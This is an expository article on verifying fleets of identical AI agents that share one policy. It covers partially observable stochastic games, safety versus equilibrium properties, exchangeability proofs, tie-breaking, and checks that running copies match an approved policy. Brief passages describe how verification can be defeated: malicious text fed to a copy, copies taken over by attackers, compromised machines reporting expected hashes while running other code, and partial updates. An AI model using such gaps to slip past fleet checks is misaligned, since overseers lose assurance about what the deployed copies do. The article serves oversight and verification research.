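# Verifying fleets of identical AI agents that each see only part of the situation

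## What a fleet of identical agents is and what can be verified about it

A fleet of identical agents is a group of AI systems that run the same policy at the same time in the same environment. A policy is a rule, today usually a neural network, that takes what an agent has observed so far and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Each running instance is called a copy, and n is the number of copies. A robotaxi company's cars are one example of a fleet. They all run the same driving policy, and each car observes only the streets around it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes another, in which 1,000 language-model agents work on a single mathematical proof.

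Agents share one policy largely for efficiency. The learner can draw on the experience of every agent at once, and afterwards there is only one network to store, update and inspect. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, this is called parameter sharing, and *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces it back to 1993. Inspecting the shared network is not enough to verify the fleet, because the copies affect one another through the world they share, and the fleet can fail in ways that no copy does when it runs alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warned that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into unwanted outcomes across the system. Verifying a fleet therefore means establishing something about all n copies together.

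### The formal model

Time runs in steps. At each step every copy acts, the world changes in a way that depends on all the actions together, and each copy receives its own observation of the result, updates its memory and acts again. The standard mathematical form of this is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. In the definition that Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, use, a POSG consists of:

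- a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set S of states of the world, and a probability distribution b₀ over the state in which the game starts;
- for each agent i, a finite set Aᵢ of actions and a finite set Oᵢ of observations;
- probabilities P(s′, o | s, a), the chance that joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s takes the world to state s′ and produces the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ);
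- for each agent i, a reward function Rᵢ(s, a).

Observability is partial because agent i receives only its own observation oᵢ, not the state s or the other agents' observations. At step t it can use only its local history hᵢ, the sequence of its own past actions and observations. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after each history. Since histories grow without limit, a real machine has to keep a summary. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) uses a simple form of summary called a finite-state controller, which has a fixed set of memory states, a rule for acting in each, and a rule for moving between them when an observation arrives.

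A fleet of copies is a POSG with one extra condition, π₁ = π₂ = … = πₙ = π.

If all agents have the same reward function, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). If there is only one agent, it is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The one-agent case also matters for large fleets, because if n − 1 copies keep to the shared policy, the remaining agent faces a POMDP in which the other copies are part of the environment.

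Identical weights do not determine which of these games a fleet is playing. A company's warehouse robots fit the Dec-POMDP because they all work towards the same throughput. Copies of one language model that each serve a different customer do not fit it, because the customers want different things from the shared budget or codebase. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) introduces four test environments of this second kind.

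Finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is complete for the complexity class NEXP even with two agents and a finite number of steps, which in practice may mean doubly exponential running time. Verification avoids this search because the policy π is already fixed. No decisions remain, so the world and the copies' memories together form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. But the chain can be very large, with up to |S| × mⁿ states if each copy has m memory states. Ten copies with ten memory states each, in a world of five states, allow up to 50 billion.

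### Why one policy does not mean one behaviour

Copies of one policy can act differently at the same moment, because what the policy prescribes depends on each copy's situation (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022, *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*). Cars at different junctions receive different observations, and even cars at the same junction may have different memories if only one of them has just met a closed road.

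Even copies with identical histories can act differently if their policy is random. Emmons and colleagues give the example of two identical self-driving taxis that should each pick up a different group of passengers. If both taxis follow a rule without randomness, they pick the same group. If each chooses by tossing a fair coin, they pick different groups half the time, which is the best a shared rule can do in this example.

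Randomization only helps identical agents if each agent makes its own random draws. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, explicitly exclude any shared random seed, and in their model the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, π(a₁ | h₁) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ). Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, treat the random seed as an input to the policy, which the agents may or may not share. Either convention works, but whoever verifies a fleet has to know which one the deployed system satisfies.

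Agents that share one policy can still behave quite differently if each receives its own index number as part of its observation, because one set of weights can then hold a different behaviour for each index. Engineers often use this technique, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as standard with parameter sharing.

### The running example: copies on a shared channel

In a toy fleet small enough to calculate by hand, the copies share a radio channel and cannot observe each other. At every step, each copy sends a message with probability p, independently of everything else. If exactly one copy sends, the message gets through, but if two or more send, the messages collide and are lost. This is a simplified form of slotted Aloha, a classic protocol for shared channels.

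The chance that nobody sends is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one copy sends is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹: there are n candidates for the sender, that copy sends with probability p, and the other n − 1 stay silent. Everything else is a collision, so

P(collision) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

With p = 0.1 this gives:

| Copies | Nobody sends | Exactly one sends | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 18.0% | 1.0% |
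| 3 | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 29.2% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 99.97% |

Every copy behaves the same way in each row, but the number of pairs that could clash rises from 1 among two copies to 45 among ten and 4,950 among a hundred. A single copy tested alone never collides, and a pair collides once in a hundred steps. Throughput can also be misleading because it improves at first as copies are added. For a given small p, the channel works best at around n = 1/p copies. *Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) shows that the success rate at that point is close to 1/e, or about 37%. An engineer who scaled the fleet from two copies to ten would see deliveries more than double, but at a hundred copies almost none would get through.

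Real fleets have had the same problem. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for confirmation before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this worked in smaller outages. In December 2025, a blackout hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. No single request for confirmation was a mistake, but the requests spiked, and the backlog caused delays that added to the congestion. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to sort out if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

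The 2004 POSG paper by Bernstein and colleagues tested its algorithm on an earlier, more elaborate version of the channel problem. Two nodes share a channel, and each can hold one waiting message and receives a noisy signal of whether the last message got through. The best pair of plans over four steps earned 3.89 out of a possible 4, with the two nodes following different plans. Copies that receive the same inputs and have nothing to tell them apart cannot follow different plans.

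### Safety and equilibrium

People ask two different things about a fleet: whether it will do something bad, and whether anyone who controls a single copy could profit by changing it.

A safety property is a statement that some bad event never happens, or happens with at most a stated probability. A precise statement must specify the event, the period and the bound. "Collisions occur on at most 5% of steps" holds for three copies on the channel but not four. "The fleet gets through 100 steps without a collision" fails 63% of the time with only two copies, because the 1% risk at each step accumulates.

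Equilibrium concerns incentives. Write Vᵢ for the total reward that agent i can expect. A best response is a strategy that earns agent i the most while all the others keep theirs, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is already playing a best response. Exact equilibrium is usually too much to ask of a trained network, so verifiers work with a tolerance ε. Following Liu and Zhang, define

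gap(π) = maxᵢ [ max over π′ of Vᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π, π₋ᵢ) ],

where π₋ᵢ means that all the agents except i keep to the shared policy. If the gap is at most ε, the fleet is in an ε-Nash equilibrium: no single agent can gain more than ε by switching. The inner maximum runs over every strategy that agent i could carry out with its own information, however unlike π it may be. A test that tries only small changes to the weights can therefore miss the profitable one.

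Neither property implies the other. Emmons and colleagues' coin-tossing taxis are in a Nash equilibrium, since a taxi cannot improve the outcome while the other one is tossing a coin, and yet half the time one group of passengers gets no ride. Conversely, a channel policy of never sending rules out collisions completely, but any user who wanted a message delivered would gain by altering their copy. (Whether the policy with p = 0.1 is an equilibrium depends on what the copies are rewarded for, and later sections work it out.)

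Incentives are still worth asking about when every copy runs the same frozen weights and has no choice in the matter, because copies can deviate from the shared policy for other reasons. A deviation, meaning any departure from that policy, can be a fault, such as a failed sensor or a jammed transmitter. It can also come from an attacker who takes over a copy, a user who modifies their own agent to be pushier than the rest, or a partial update that leaves some of the fleet on last week's version.

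Self-interested users, faults and attackers call for different checks. The Nash condition fits the self-interested user best, because a user has no reason to change a copy if the effort or risk outweighs a gain of ε. It offers no protection against a fault, which does not pursue a payoff, or against an attacker willing to lose reward so long as others lose more. The gap measures only the deviating agent's gain, not the harm to everyone else. Suppose one of ten copies on the channel jams and sends at every step. A collision now occurs whenever any of the other nine sends, and the collision rate rises from 26.4% to 61.3%. Checking a fleet with one faulty member is a safety question, and *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2023) reports automated procedures for a version of it, which establish whether a system tolerates a given ratio of faulty to working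 agents.

Partial updates fall outside the Nash condition for another reason. The condition covers only deviations by one copy at a time, but an update that reaches half the fleet is a joint deviation by many copies.

An attacker who feeds a copy malicious text without changing its weights has not changed its policy. In the formal model, that text is an observation, so the attacker belongs in the description of the world. A safety analysis that leaves the attacker out will miss the attack.

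### How many copies, and how strong the assurance

Any claim about a fleet also has a scope, meaning the fleet sizes n it covers. It may cover one particular n, such as the 40 robots in one warehouse. It may cover every n, which a manufacturer needs if it does not know how many units customers will buy. Or it may cover very large n, where an approximation replaces the individual copies with their average behaviour and becomes more accurate as the fleet grows.

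Results for one scope do not automatically carry over to another. Fleets of two and three copies meet the 5% limit, but a fleet of four does not, so the claim for every n is false. Checking every fleet size is impossible, so a proof for all n needs a further argument. One option is to find a cutoff, a number of copies such that checking fleets up to that size is enough to decide the claim for all larger ones. Kouvaros notes that cutoffs do not always exist and that the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

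The collision rate for very large n depends on how the policy changes as the fleet grows. If p stays at 0.1, the rate tends to 100%. If p is set to 1/n, the average number of senders per step stays at one and the collision rate levels off at 1 − 2/e, again about 26.4%. Setting p to 1/n also gives a good bound for every n, since the rate stays between 25% and 26.5% for any fleet of two or more copies. But a copy that cannot observe the others does not know n, so someone has to tell it the number and update it as copies join and leave.

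Assurance varies in strength independently of scope. The weakest kind is a test without a bound, in which someone runs the fleet and reports any trouble they find. Two copies on the channel will get through twenty steps without a collision 82% of the time, so one such run is poor evidence that collisions cannot happen.

Tests that find no collisions can still give a statistical bound on the collision rate. If 299 independent steps pass without a collision, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce that result less than one time in twenty. Calculating the bound does not require access to the inside of the policy, which makes this method attractive for very large networks. However, the test conditions must match those of deployment, including fleet size, so further testing with two copies would not tighten the estimate for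 ten.

A proof covers every behaviour that the model allows, including rare ones that sampling would probably miss. The collision formula is a small proof of this sort, valid for all n. But a proof does not guarantee that the machines match the model. Suppose an engineer creates ten copies by cloning one running instance, including the state of its random-number generator. The copies then draw the same numbers at every step, so either all ten send or none do. Collisions would occur on 10% of steps instead of the 26.4% the formula gives, but no message would ever get through, because every attempt to send would collide.

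## Building symmetry into the policy, its inputs and the environment

An engineer can make the copies in a fleet interchangeable, but sharing weights is not enough. The inputs must also contain nothing that singles out a copy or depends on the order of a list, and the environment must treat all copies alike from the first step. Whatever a verifier proves about one copy then applies to the rest. However, interchangeable copies cannot divide work among themselves without making random choices.

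### Weights and inputs

Sharing weights is easy because every copy loads the same file. (The next section covers whether the running machines did load it.) But copies with the same weights can still behave differently if they receive an index number or any other input that identifies each copy. In a language-model agent, this could be a line in the prompt such as "you are agent 3 of 10", or just a folder name that ends in 3.

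The order of inputs is easier to overlook. A car that observes four other cars receives four descriptions, which its software has to put in some order. If the network's output depends on that order, two cars in the same situation may act differently. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, list several things that can reorder a robot team's inputs, including communication, batching and changes in membership.

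Some networks cannot react to order at all. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the two standard definitions. For a permutation σ, which rearranges a list x of inputs, a function f is

- permutation invariant if f(σx) = f(x), so that shuffling the inputs leaves the output unchanged;
- permutation equivariant if f(σx) = σf(x), so that shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way.

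A copy that chooses only its own action needs invariance to reordering the other copies, while a central network that computes every copy's action needs equivariance.

The simplest invariant design is a set network. It applies one function φ to the description of each other copy, adds the results, and combines the total with the copy's own observation. The sum φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + φ(x₃) is the same in any order. Graph networks do this repeatedly. In *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026), each agent sums the messages from its neighbours, updates its own features by a rule that respects permutations, then exchanges messages again. Attention networks replace the plain sum with a weighted one, whose weights depend on each description's content, not its position in the list. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025)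 points out that attention also lets the same network accept different numbers of agents.

Transformers use attention, but they usually add a learned vector to each input to mark its position, and in multi-agent work they often add another to mark the agent's identity. Thakur and Singhal note that these additions generally destroy the equivariance. A language model has the same problem because it reads its prompt as a sequence. A partial fix is to sort the list by something every copy can compute, such as distance from itself, before putting it in the prompt.

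Another, riskier approach is to keep the order-sensitive network and train it to ignore order. Thakur and Singhal trained three simulated agents to spread out over three landmarks, using a transformer with identity and position markers. When they shuffled the inputs, about half of the agents' preferred actions changed. A mild training penalty for order sensitivity cut this to 20%, but the share of steps on which all three agents took the same action rose from 19% to 74%. With four agents, the same penalty produced a policy that passed the shuffling test perfectly because all four agents always did the same thing. That policy also earned the highest reward of the six four-agent policies compared, although each was trained only once. Neither the reward nor the shuffling test would have revealed this problem, so Thakur and Singhal recommend also measuring the diversity of actions.

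### The environment and the exchangeability result

The world's state contains a part for each copy, such as its position and battery level, and a part that they share. Write σs for the state in which σ has exchanged the copies' parts and left the shared part alone, and use σa, σo and σh in the same way for joint actions, observations and histories. The environment treats the copies alike if, for every σ,

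P(σs′, σo | σs, σa) = P(s′, o | s, a) and b₀(σs) = b₀(s).

The first equation means that exchanging copies does not change how the world responds to them. The second means that no copy has a privileged starting position. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) adopts conditions like the first for agents it calls indistinguishable, which have the same actions and observations and can be exchanged without affecting transitions, observations or rewards.

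Suppose that the environment meets both conditions, that all copies run one policy π whose inputs carry no identity or order, and that each copy makes its own random draws. Then at every step, and for every permutation σ,

Pr(σs, σh) = Pr(s, h).

Exchanging copies does not change the probability of any joint history. Statisticians call such a distribution exchangeable. The proof is by induction on time.

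At the start all histories are empty, so the claim is just b₀(σs) = b₀(s). Now assume that the claim holds at step t. The probability that the copies then take joint action a, receive joint observation o and leave the world in state s′ is

Pr(s′, hao) = Σₛ Pr(s, h) × π(a₁ | h₁) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ) × P(s′, o | s, a).

When we apply σ to everything on the right, the factor Pr(s, h) keeps its value by the assumption for step t. The product of the π terms contains the same factors in a different order. The last factor keeps its value by the condition on the environment. The sum still runs over every state once, so the total is unchanged and the claim holds at step t + 1.

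Every copy therefore has the same chance of any given failure. If a verifier shows that copy 1 fails with probability at most one in a million, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies fails is at most one in a thousand, however strongly their failures are correlated.

Copies can be exchangeable without being independent or performing well. The ten cloned copies in the last section were exchangeable even though they shared their random draws. A shared seed violates the assumption of separate draws, but the proof still holds for each value of the seed.

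Unequal hardware breaks exchangeability. Suppose three copies on the shared channel each send with probability 0.1 per step, but copy 3 has a transmitter strong enough to drown out the others. Copy 3 gets a message through on 10% of steps. Copy 1 gets one through only when it sends and both others are silent, which happens on 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1% of steps. All three still run the same policy, but measurements of copy 1 no longer apply to copy 3.

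The order in which requests arrive can break symmetry in a less obvious way. A server that handles requests first come, first served treats the copies alike if their delays follow the same distribution, but not if one copy is in the same building as the server and its requests usually arrive first. A fixed starting layout also breaks symmetry if, say, robot 1 always begins next to the exit. As Wang and Lawry point out, analyzing a model's symmetry cannot reveal a physical difference that the model leaves out.

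### When only some exchanges are harmless

Many fleets have less symmetry than this. If robots stand around a circular track, swapping two of them changes who is next to whom, but moving every robot one place along does not. Bouyer, Markey and Vester (2014), in *Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Partial Observation*, define symmetry in a way that covers such cases.

In their model each player moves through its own copy of one graph of states, and observes the other players only in part. For every pair of players i and j there is a permutation τᵢⱼ that takes i to j. If τᵢⱼ takes k to l, then l is to j what k is to i, for example the neighbour on the right. The game is symmetric if these permutations satisfy the following conditions:

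- they are consistent, so that τᵢᵢ moves nobody and going from i to k and then from k to j gives the same result as τᵢⱼ;
- player i cannot tell two situations apart exactly when player j cannot tell them apart after τᵢⱼ has renamed the players;
- a course of play meets player i's objective exactly when the renamed course of play meets player j's.

Bouyer and colleagues give the example of a card tournament with two tables of three. Each player knows their own cards and how many cards the other two at the table hold, but nothing about the other table. Players 0, 1 and 2 share a table, with player 1 on player 0's right and player 2 on player 1's right. The permutation τ₀₁ therefore takes 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, and may shuffle the players at the other table in any way.

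Their Lemma 8 shows that a strategy for one player determines the strategies of all the others. Given any strategy for player 0 that uses only what player 0 can observe, player i renames everyone as seen from their own position and does what player 0 would do. The result is always a symmetric set of strategies, so a verifier checking whether it is an equilibrium has one strategy to examine instead of n. The lemma gives engineers a reason to describe other copies by their relation to the observer, such as "the robot ahead of you", rather than by number.

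Wang and Lawry start with a given game and ask which of its agents are of the same type. They consider an exchange of agents, together with any matching relabelling of states, actions and observations. They then calculate each agent's expected reward from every state and joint history in two ways, either relabelling the policy before calculating the rewards or calculating the rewards first and relabelling them afterwards. If the results agree for every policy that the agents could follow without sharing random draws, the exchange is a policy-evaluation symmetry. Two agents have the same structural type if some such symmetry maps one to the other.

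An exchange passes this test whenever it preserves each of the transition, observation and reward functions. Wang and Lawry prove this by induction backwards from the last step, using expected rewards instead of the histories used in the proof above. They also show that an exchange can pass without preserving all three functions. In their two-agent game, an exchange changes some transition probabilities but leaves all expected rewards the same, so the agents share a type even though the environment does not treat them identically.

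The definition may be too loose for a safety proof because it compares averages, so two agents of the same type can still have different spreads of outcomes. If the reward does not account for crashes, agents of the same type may crash at different rates. A verifier can include crashes in the reward or require the stricter separate conditions. Those conditions are also easier to check, since Wang and Lawry offer no general algorithm for finding policy-evaluation symmetries.

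They also show that agents with a common goal are not necessarily alike. If two agents both receive a reward equal to the first agent's action, they share a goal, but only the first agent can affect the reward. An operator can accidentally split copies of one type into different types by giving their rewards unequal weights when adding them up, perhaps because some customers pay more.

### A modelling language that cannot express asymmetry

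Checking a symmetry condition for every permutation takes work, and a later edit to the model can break the symmetry. *Better Verification Through Symmetry* (Ip and Dill, 1993) avoids the check by restricting the language in which engineers write the model. Ip and Dill added a data type called a scalarset, a finite set whose elements have no order, to Murφ, a Stanford tool that verifies hardware protocols by exploring every state a system can reach.

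An engineer who declares the processor numbers to be a scalarset may store them, test whether two are equal and use them to look up entries in an array. The language does not allow arithmetic on them, less-than comparisons or naming a particular element. Loops over a scalarset are legal only if no pass reads or changes what another pass has changed, so the order of the passes cannot matter. On the shared channel, an engineer cannot write the rules "copy 3 sends first", "the lowest number sends first" or "after copy i, copy i + 1 sends". The rule "send if no other copy holds the token" is allowed.

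These restrictions work because an equality test gives the same result after a consistent renaming. Suppose processor 1 holds some data and a directory records the number 1. If processors 1 and 2 trade places, processor 2 holds the data and the directory records 2. The test "is this the processor in the directory?" gives the same result as before, but a test such as "is the number below 2?" would not. Ip and Dill prove that every permutation of a scalarset's elements is an automorphism of the system's state graph, meaning that it maps the graph of states and transitions exactly onto itself. The checker can then treat permuted states as one and explore fewer states, as a later section describes.

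The SMV model checker has the same type with similar rules. According to its tutorial page *Exploiting Symmetry*, an engineer can make an ordinary index symmetric by changing one declaration. Ip and Dill considered detecting symmetric variables automatically, but preferred an explicit type because it lets the compiler report an operation that breaks symmetry by mistake.

A scalarset always gives full symmetry, so it does not fit the card tables or the circular track, where "next on the right" matters. It also guarantees symmetry only in the model. If the real network takes an index number as input, it does arithmetic on that number, so a scalarset model, which forbids such arithmetic, describes a different policy.

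### Why deterministic copies cannot break a tie

In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that identical processors without random numbers cannot reliably choose a leader. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, retell her argument for a ring of four. Processors on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so when one concludes that it is the leader, the one opposite does too. The ring ends up with at least two leaders, or the procedure never finishes.

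The textbook chapter *Leader Election* gives the general argument, another induction, for a ring in which all processors act in step. All of them begin in the same state. If they are in the same state at the start of a round, they send and receive the same messages and perform the same computation, so they finish the round in the same state. They can therefore never reach a point where exactly one of them is the leader. Variable message delays may break this symmetry, but they may also preserve it, so no algorithm can be certain to finish with a leader, as Fokkink proves in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*.

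The argument doesn't depend on how capable the processors are, so it applies equally to neural networks. On the shared channel, copies that follow a deterministic rule and receive identical observations would do no better than the cloned ones.

The smallest version of the problem is the XOR game, in which two agents each pick one of two actions and win only if they pick differently. The two taxis in the last section were playing this game. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained agents on it with six standard multi-agent methods. With every method, the agents scored 0 when they took their preferred action and 0.5 when they sampled. If n agents choose at random among n actions, the probability that they all choose differently is n!/nⁿ, which is 22% for three agents and under 4% for five.

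The XOR game also limits a result about shared policies. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) argues that one shared policy can be optimal if the environment treats agents alike and each agent's observation identifies the full state. The proof swaps two agents and matches up their policies. If both agents are already in the same local state, the swap changes nothing, and the XOR game shows that sharing a policy can then halve the reward.

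Language models have the same limit. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of one model tend to duplicate each other's choice in games that reward different choices, and that knowing they are copies does not help them avoid this. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that giving the copies different labels can help. Two copies of a Qwen model had to collect eight objects in ten steps without communicating, and neither got anything if both reached for the same object. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely output, copies with identical prompts succeeded in 0.7% of episodes (one in 150). Labelling them "A0" and "A1" raised success to 92.7%, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100%.

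Even with the added randomness of temperature 1, copies with identical prompts succeeded in only 11.3% of episodes. Yuan and colleagues prove that two copies choosing among eight objects with the same probabilities will pick the same one at least an eighth of the time, whatever the model, prompt or temperature. Their chance of clearing all eight in the minimum of four steps is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

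### Ways to break ties, and what they do to later proofs

Each remedy gives the copies something to differ by, and each leaves a different amount of symmetry for a proof to use.

| Remedy | What it requires | Symmetry that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Private random draws at each tie | A separate random generator in every copy | All copies are exchangeable |
| Random identifiers, drawn once | Separate generators and enough bits | All copies are exchangeable until the draw |
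| Identifiers from the operator | A register without duplicates | Copies are exchangeable only together with their numbers |
| Assigned roles | Someone to assign and reassign them | Copies are exchangeable within each role |

Private random draws preserve the most symmetry. In Itai and Rodeh's leader election for a ring of n processors, all of them start out active. In each phase, every active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number still active. If there is one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active, and if there are none, the phase repeats. With two processors this takes two phases on average, and the average approaches about 2.44 as the ring grows. Every processor has the same chance of winning, so the exchangeability result still applies.

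Two processors are still tied after ten phases with probability 1 in 1,024, and no fixed number of phases brings this to zero. The verifier can therefore only give a probability that the copies choose a leader within ten phases, not guarantee it. The processors also need to know n, as do the copies on the channel that set p to 1/n.

Random draws work better if the copies can compare them. Patil and colleagues had each agent draw a random number at every step and broadcast it. The numbers rank the agents, and each agent ignores lower-ranked teammates when it processes information about its team. Teams of two and three agents trained this way won every XOR game. Random noise inside the network, which the agents did not share, did not improve on the standard methods. The symmetry holds for any number of agents, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy will perform well with a number it wasn't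 trained on. A policy trained with two agents and three actions scored zero when run with three agents.

A random identifier is a draw that the copy keeps. With k bits there are 2ᵏ possible identifiers, and the probability that at least two of n copies draw the same one is

1 − (1 − 1/2ᵏ)(1 − 2/2ᵏ) … (1 − (n − 1)/2ᵏ) ≈ n(n − 1)/2ᵏ⁺¹,

where the approximation holds as long as the result is small. For 1,000 copies and 32 bits this is 999,000 divided by about 8.6 billion, or 0.00012. The risk grows with the square of the fleet size, so 100,000 copies with 32-bit identifiers have a clash about 69% of the time. Going to 64 bits makes the risk negligible again.

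All of this assumes that the copies draw independently. If all 1,000 copies read their seed from the same line in a configuration file, they draw the same identifier, however many bits it has. Copies that seed from the clock in whole seconds also draw the same identifier if they start in the same second.

An operator can rule out clashes by assigning the numbers. Copy 3 then always has number 3, so the starting distribution is no longer symmetric. The rest of the environment is still symmetric if swapping two copies also swaps their numbers. A claim that doesn't single out a copy, such as "no two copies collide", then has the same probability under every assignment, so checking one is enough. A result about the copy with number 3 may not hold for the copy with number 7, because the network may treat the two numbers differently. Identifiers can also help in training. In *Emergent Coordination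 and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing them made the agents' learning updates so alike that small disturbances reinforced one another.

Roles divide the fleet into types. With one coordinator and nine workers, the induction still works for swaps among the workers, which leaves 9! of the 10! permutations, or one in ten. A proof then has to cover the coordinator separately. Roles do not settle ties among the nine workers. If the coordinator fails, the workers have to choose a successor and face Angluin's problem again.

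A dispatcher outside the fleet can break ties without favouring any agent. The proof in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (2024) averages a team's optimal plan over all permutations of the agents to make it exchangeable. In the XOR game, this means choosing at random between "first agent left, second right" and the reverse. The agents then win every time, and each is equally likely to go left or right. They cannot achieve this by tossing separate coins, but a dispatcher can arrange it by shuffling two cards and dealing one to each agent. If the model treats the cards as observations, the exchangeability result covers this case.

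Fleets also break ties through incidental differences between agents. Yuan and colleagues showed one of two agents the list of objects in reverse order. When the agents had to choose different objects, this raised the success rate of those using ReAct, a common prompting method, from 40.7% to 94.7% of episodes. When they had to choose the same object, their success rate fell from 96.7% to zero. An engineer who later standardises the lists to make the fleet symmetric would remove this accidental tie-breaker and have to replace it with a deliberate one.

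## Confirming that the running copies are the same policy

The exchangeability result in the last section assumes that every copy runs the same policy. That assumption failed for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and a routine load-balancing change later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests usually returned to the same server, so some users kept getting degraded answers while others noticed nothing.

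### What has to be equal

A language-model agent's policy includes everything that turns its history into an action. The following therefore have to match in every copy:

- the weights, and the numerical precision at which the machine stores them and computes with them;
- the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the tools;
- the sampling settings, such as temperature;
- the software version, including the inference engine that runs the model and the code that manages the agent's memory.

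Copies of the same policy may differ in their observations, memory contents and random draws. Each copy should make its own draws, because copies often need them to break ties.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing the inference engine, which is easy to overlook, can shift benchmark scores enough to change how models rank.

A verifier also needs a fixed reference to compare each copy with, because copies can match one another and still run the wrong policy. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. Copies with this bug all followed the same unintended rule.

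### Hashes and attestation

The easiest check is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short numbers computed from files. Changing a single bit of a file almost certainly changes its hash, so an operator can compare a thousand copies of a large weight file by comparing their hashes. The same method works for the system prompt, tool definitions and settings.

Copies with matching hashes may still all be running the wrong file. Developers usually publish and sign full-precision weights, but many users run a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models on the sharing site Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to reproduce them exactly. The missing details were often recoverable. For four repositories, supplying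 two omitted settings reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. Unless the quantized file is reproduced from the original weights, matching hashes show that the copies have the same file, but not that it came from the model that passed the safety tests.

A hash is also only as reliable as the machine that reports it, since a compromised machine can return the expected hash while running something else. Hardware attestation addresses this by having the processor run the software in an isolated region, measure what it loads at launch, and sign the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. The verifier can also send a fresh random number to include in the signed report, so that an old report cannot be reused.

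*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation that covers both the main processor and the GPU. To cover the weights as well, the attested server in *Attestable Audit* (2026) hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The verifier can trust the hash because the attestation identifies the code that computed it.

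Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity" (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026), so faulty code passes if it was approved. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs came from a compiler that sometimes dropped the most probable next word, but only at certain batch sizes, and a launch measurement would not have revealed it. Attesting each server would not have caught the routing error either, because the servers were running what they were supposed to run, so the operator has to check the routing too.

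### Why the same weights give different outputs

The remaining checks examine outputs, which can differ even between honest copies given the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting that should produce identical text. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that all the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). From the 103rd, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

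The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the GPU splits its long sums differently depending on the batch's size, so the same request produces slightly different numbers on a busy server and a quiet one. This usually doesn't change the output, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

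In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

In a fleet, one copy's action can therefore depend on the requests other copies are sending at the same moment, even if the copies never communicate. The formal model instead treats the copies' choices as independent given their histories, and treats a policy at temperature 0 as deterministic. A verifier can add the rounding effects to the model or ask the operator to remove them.

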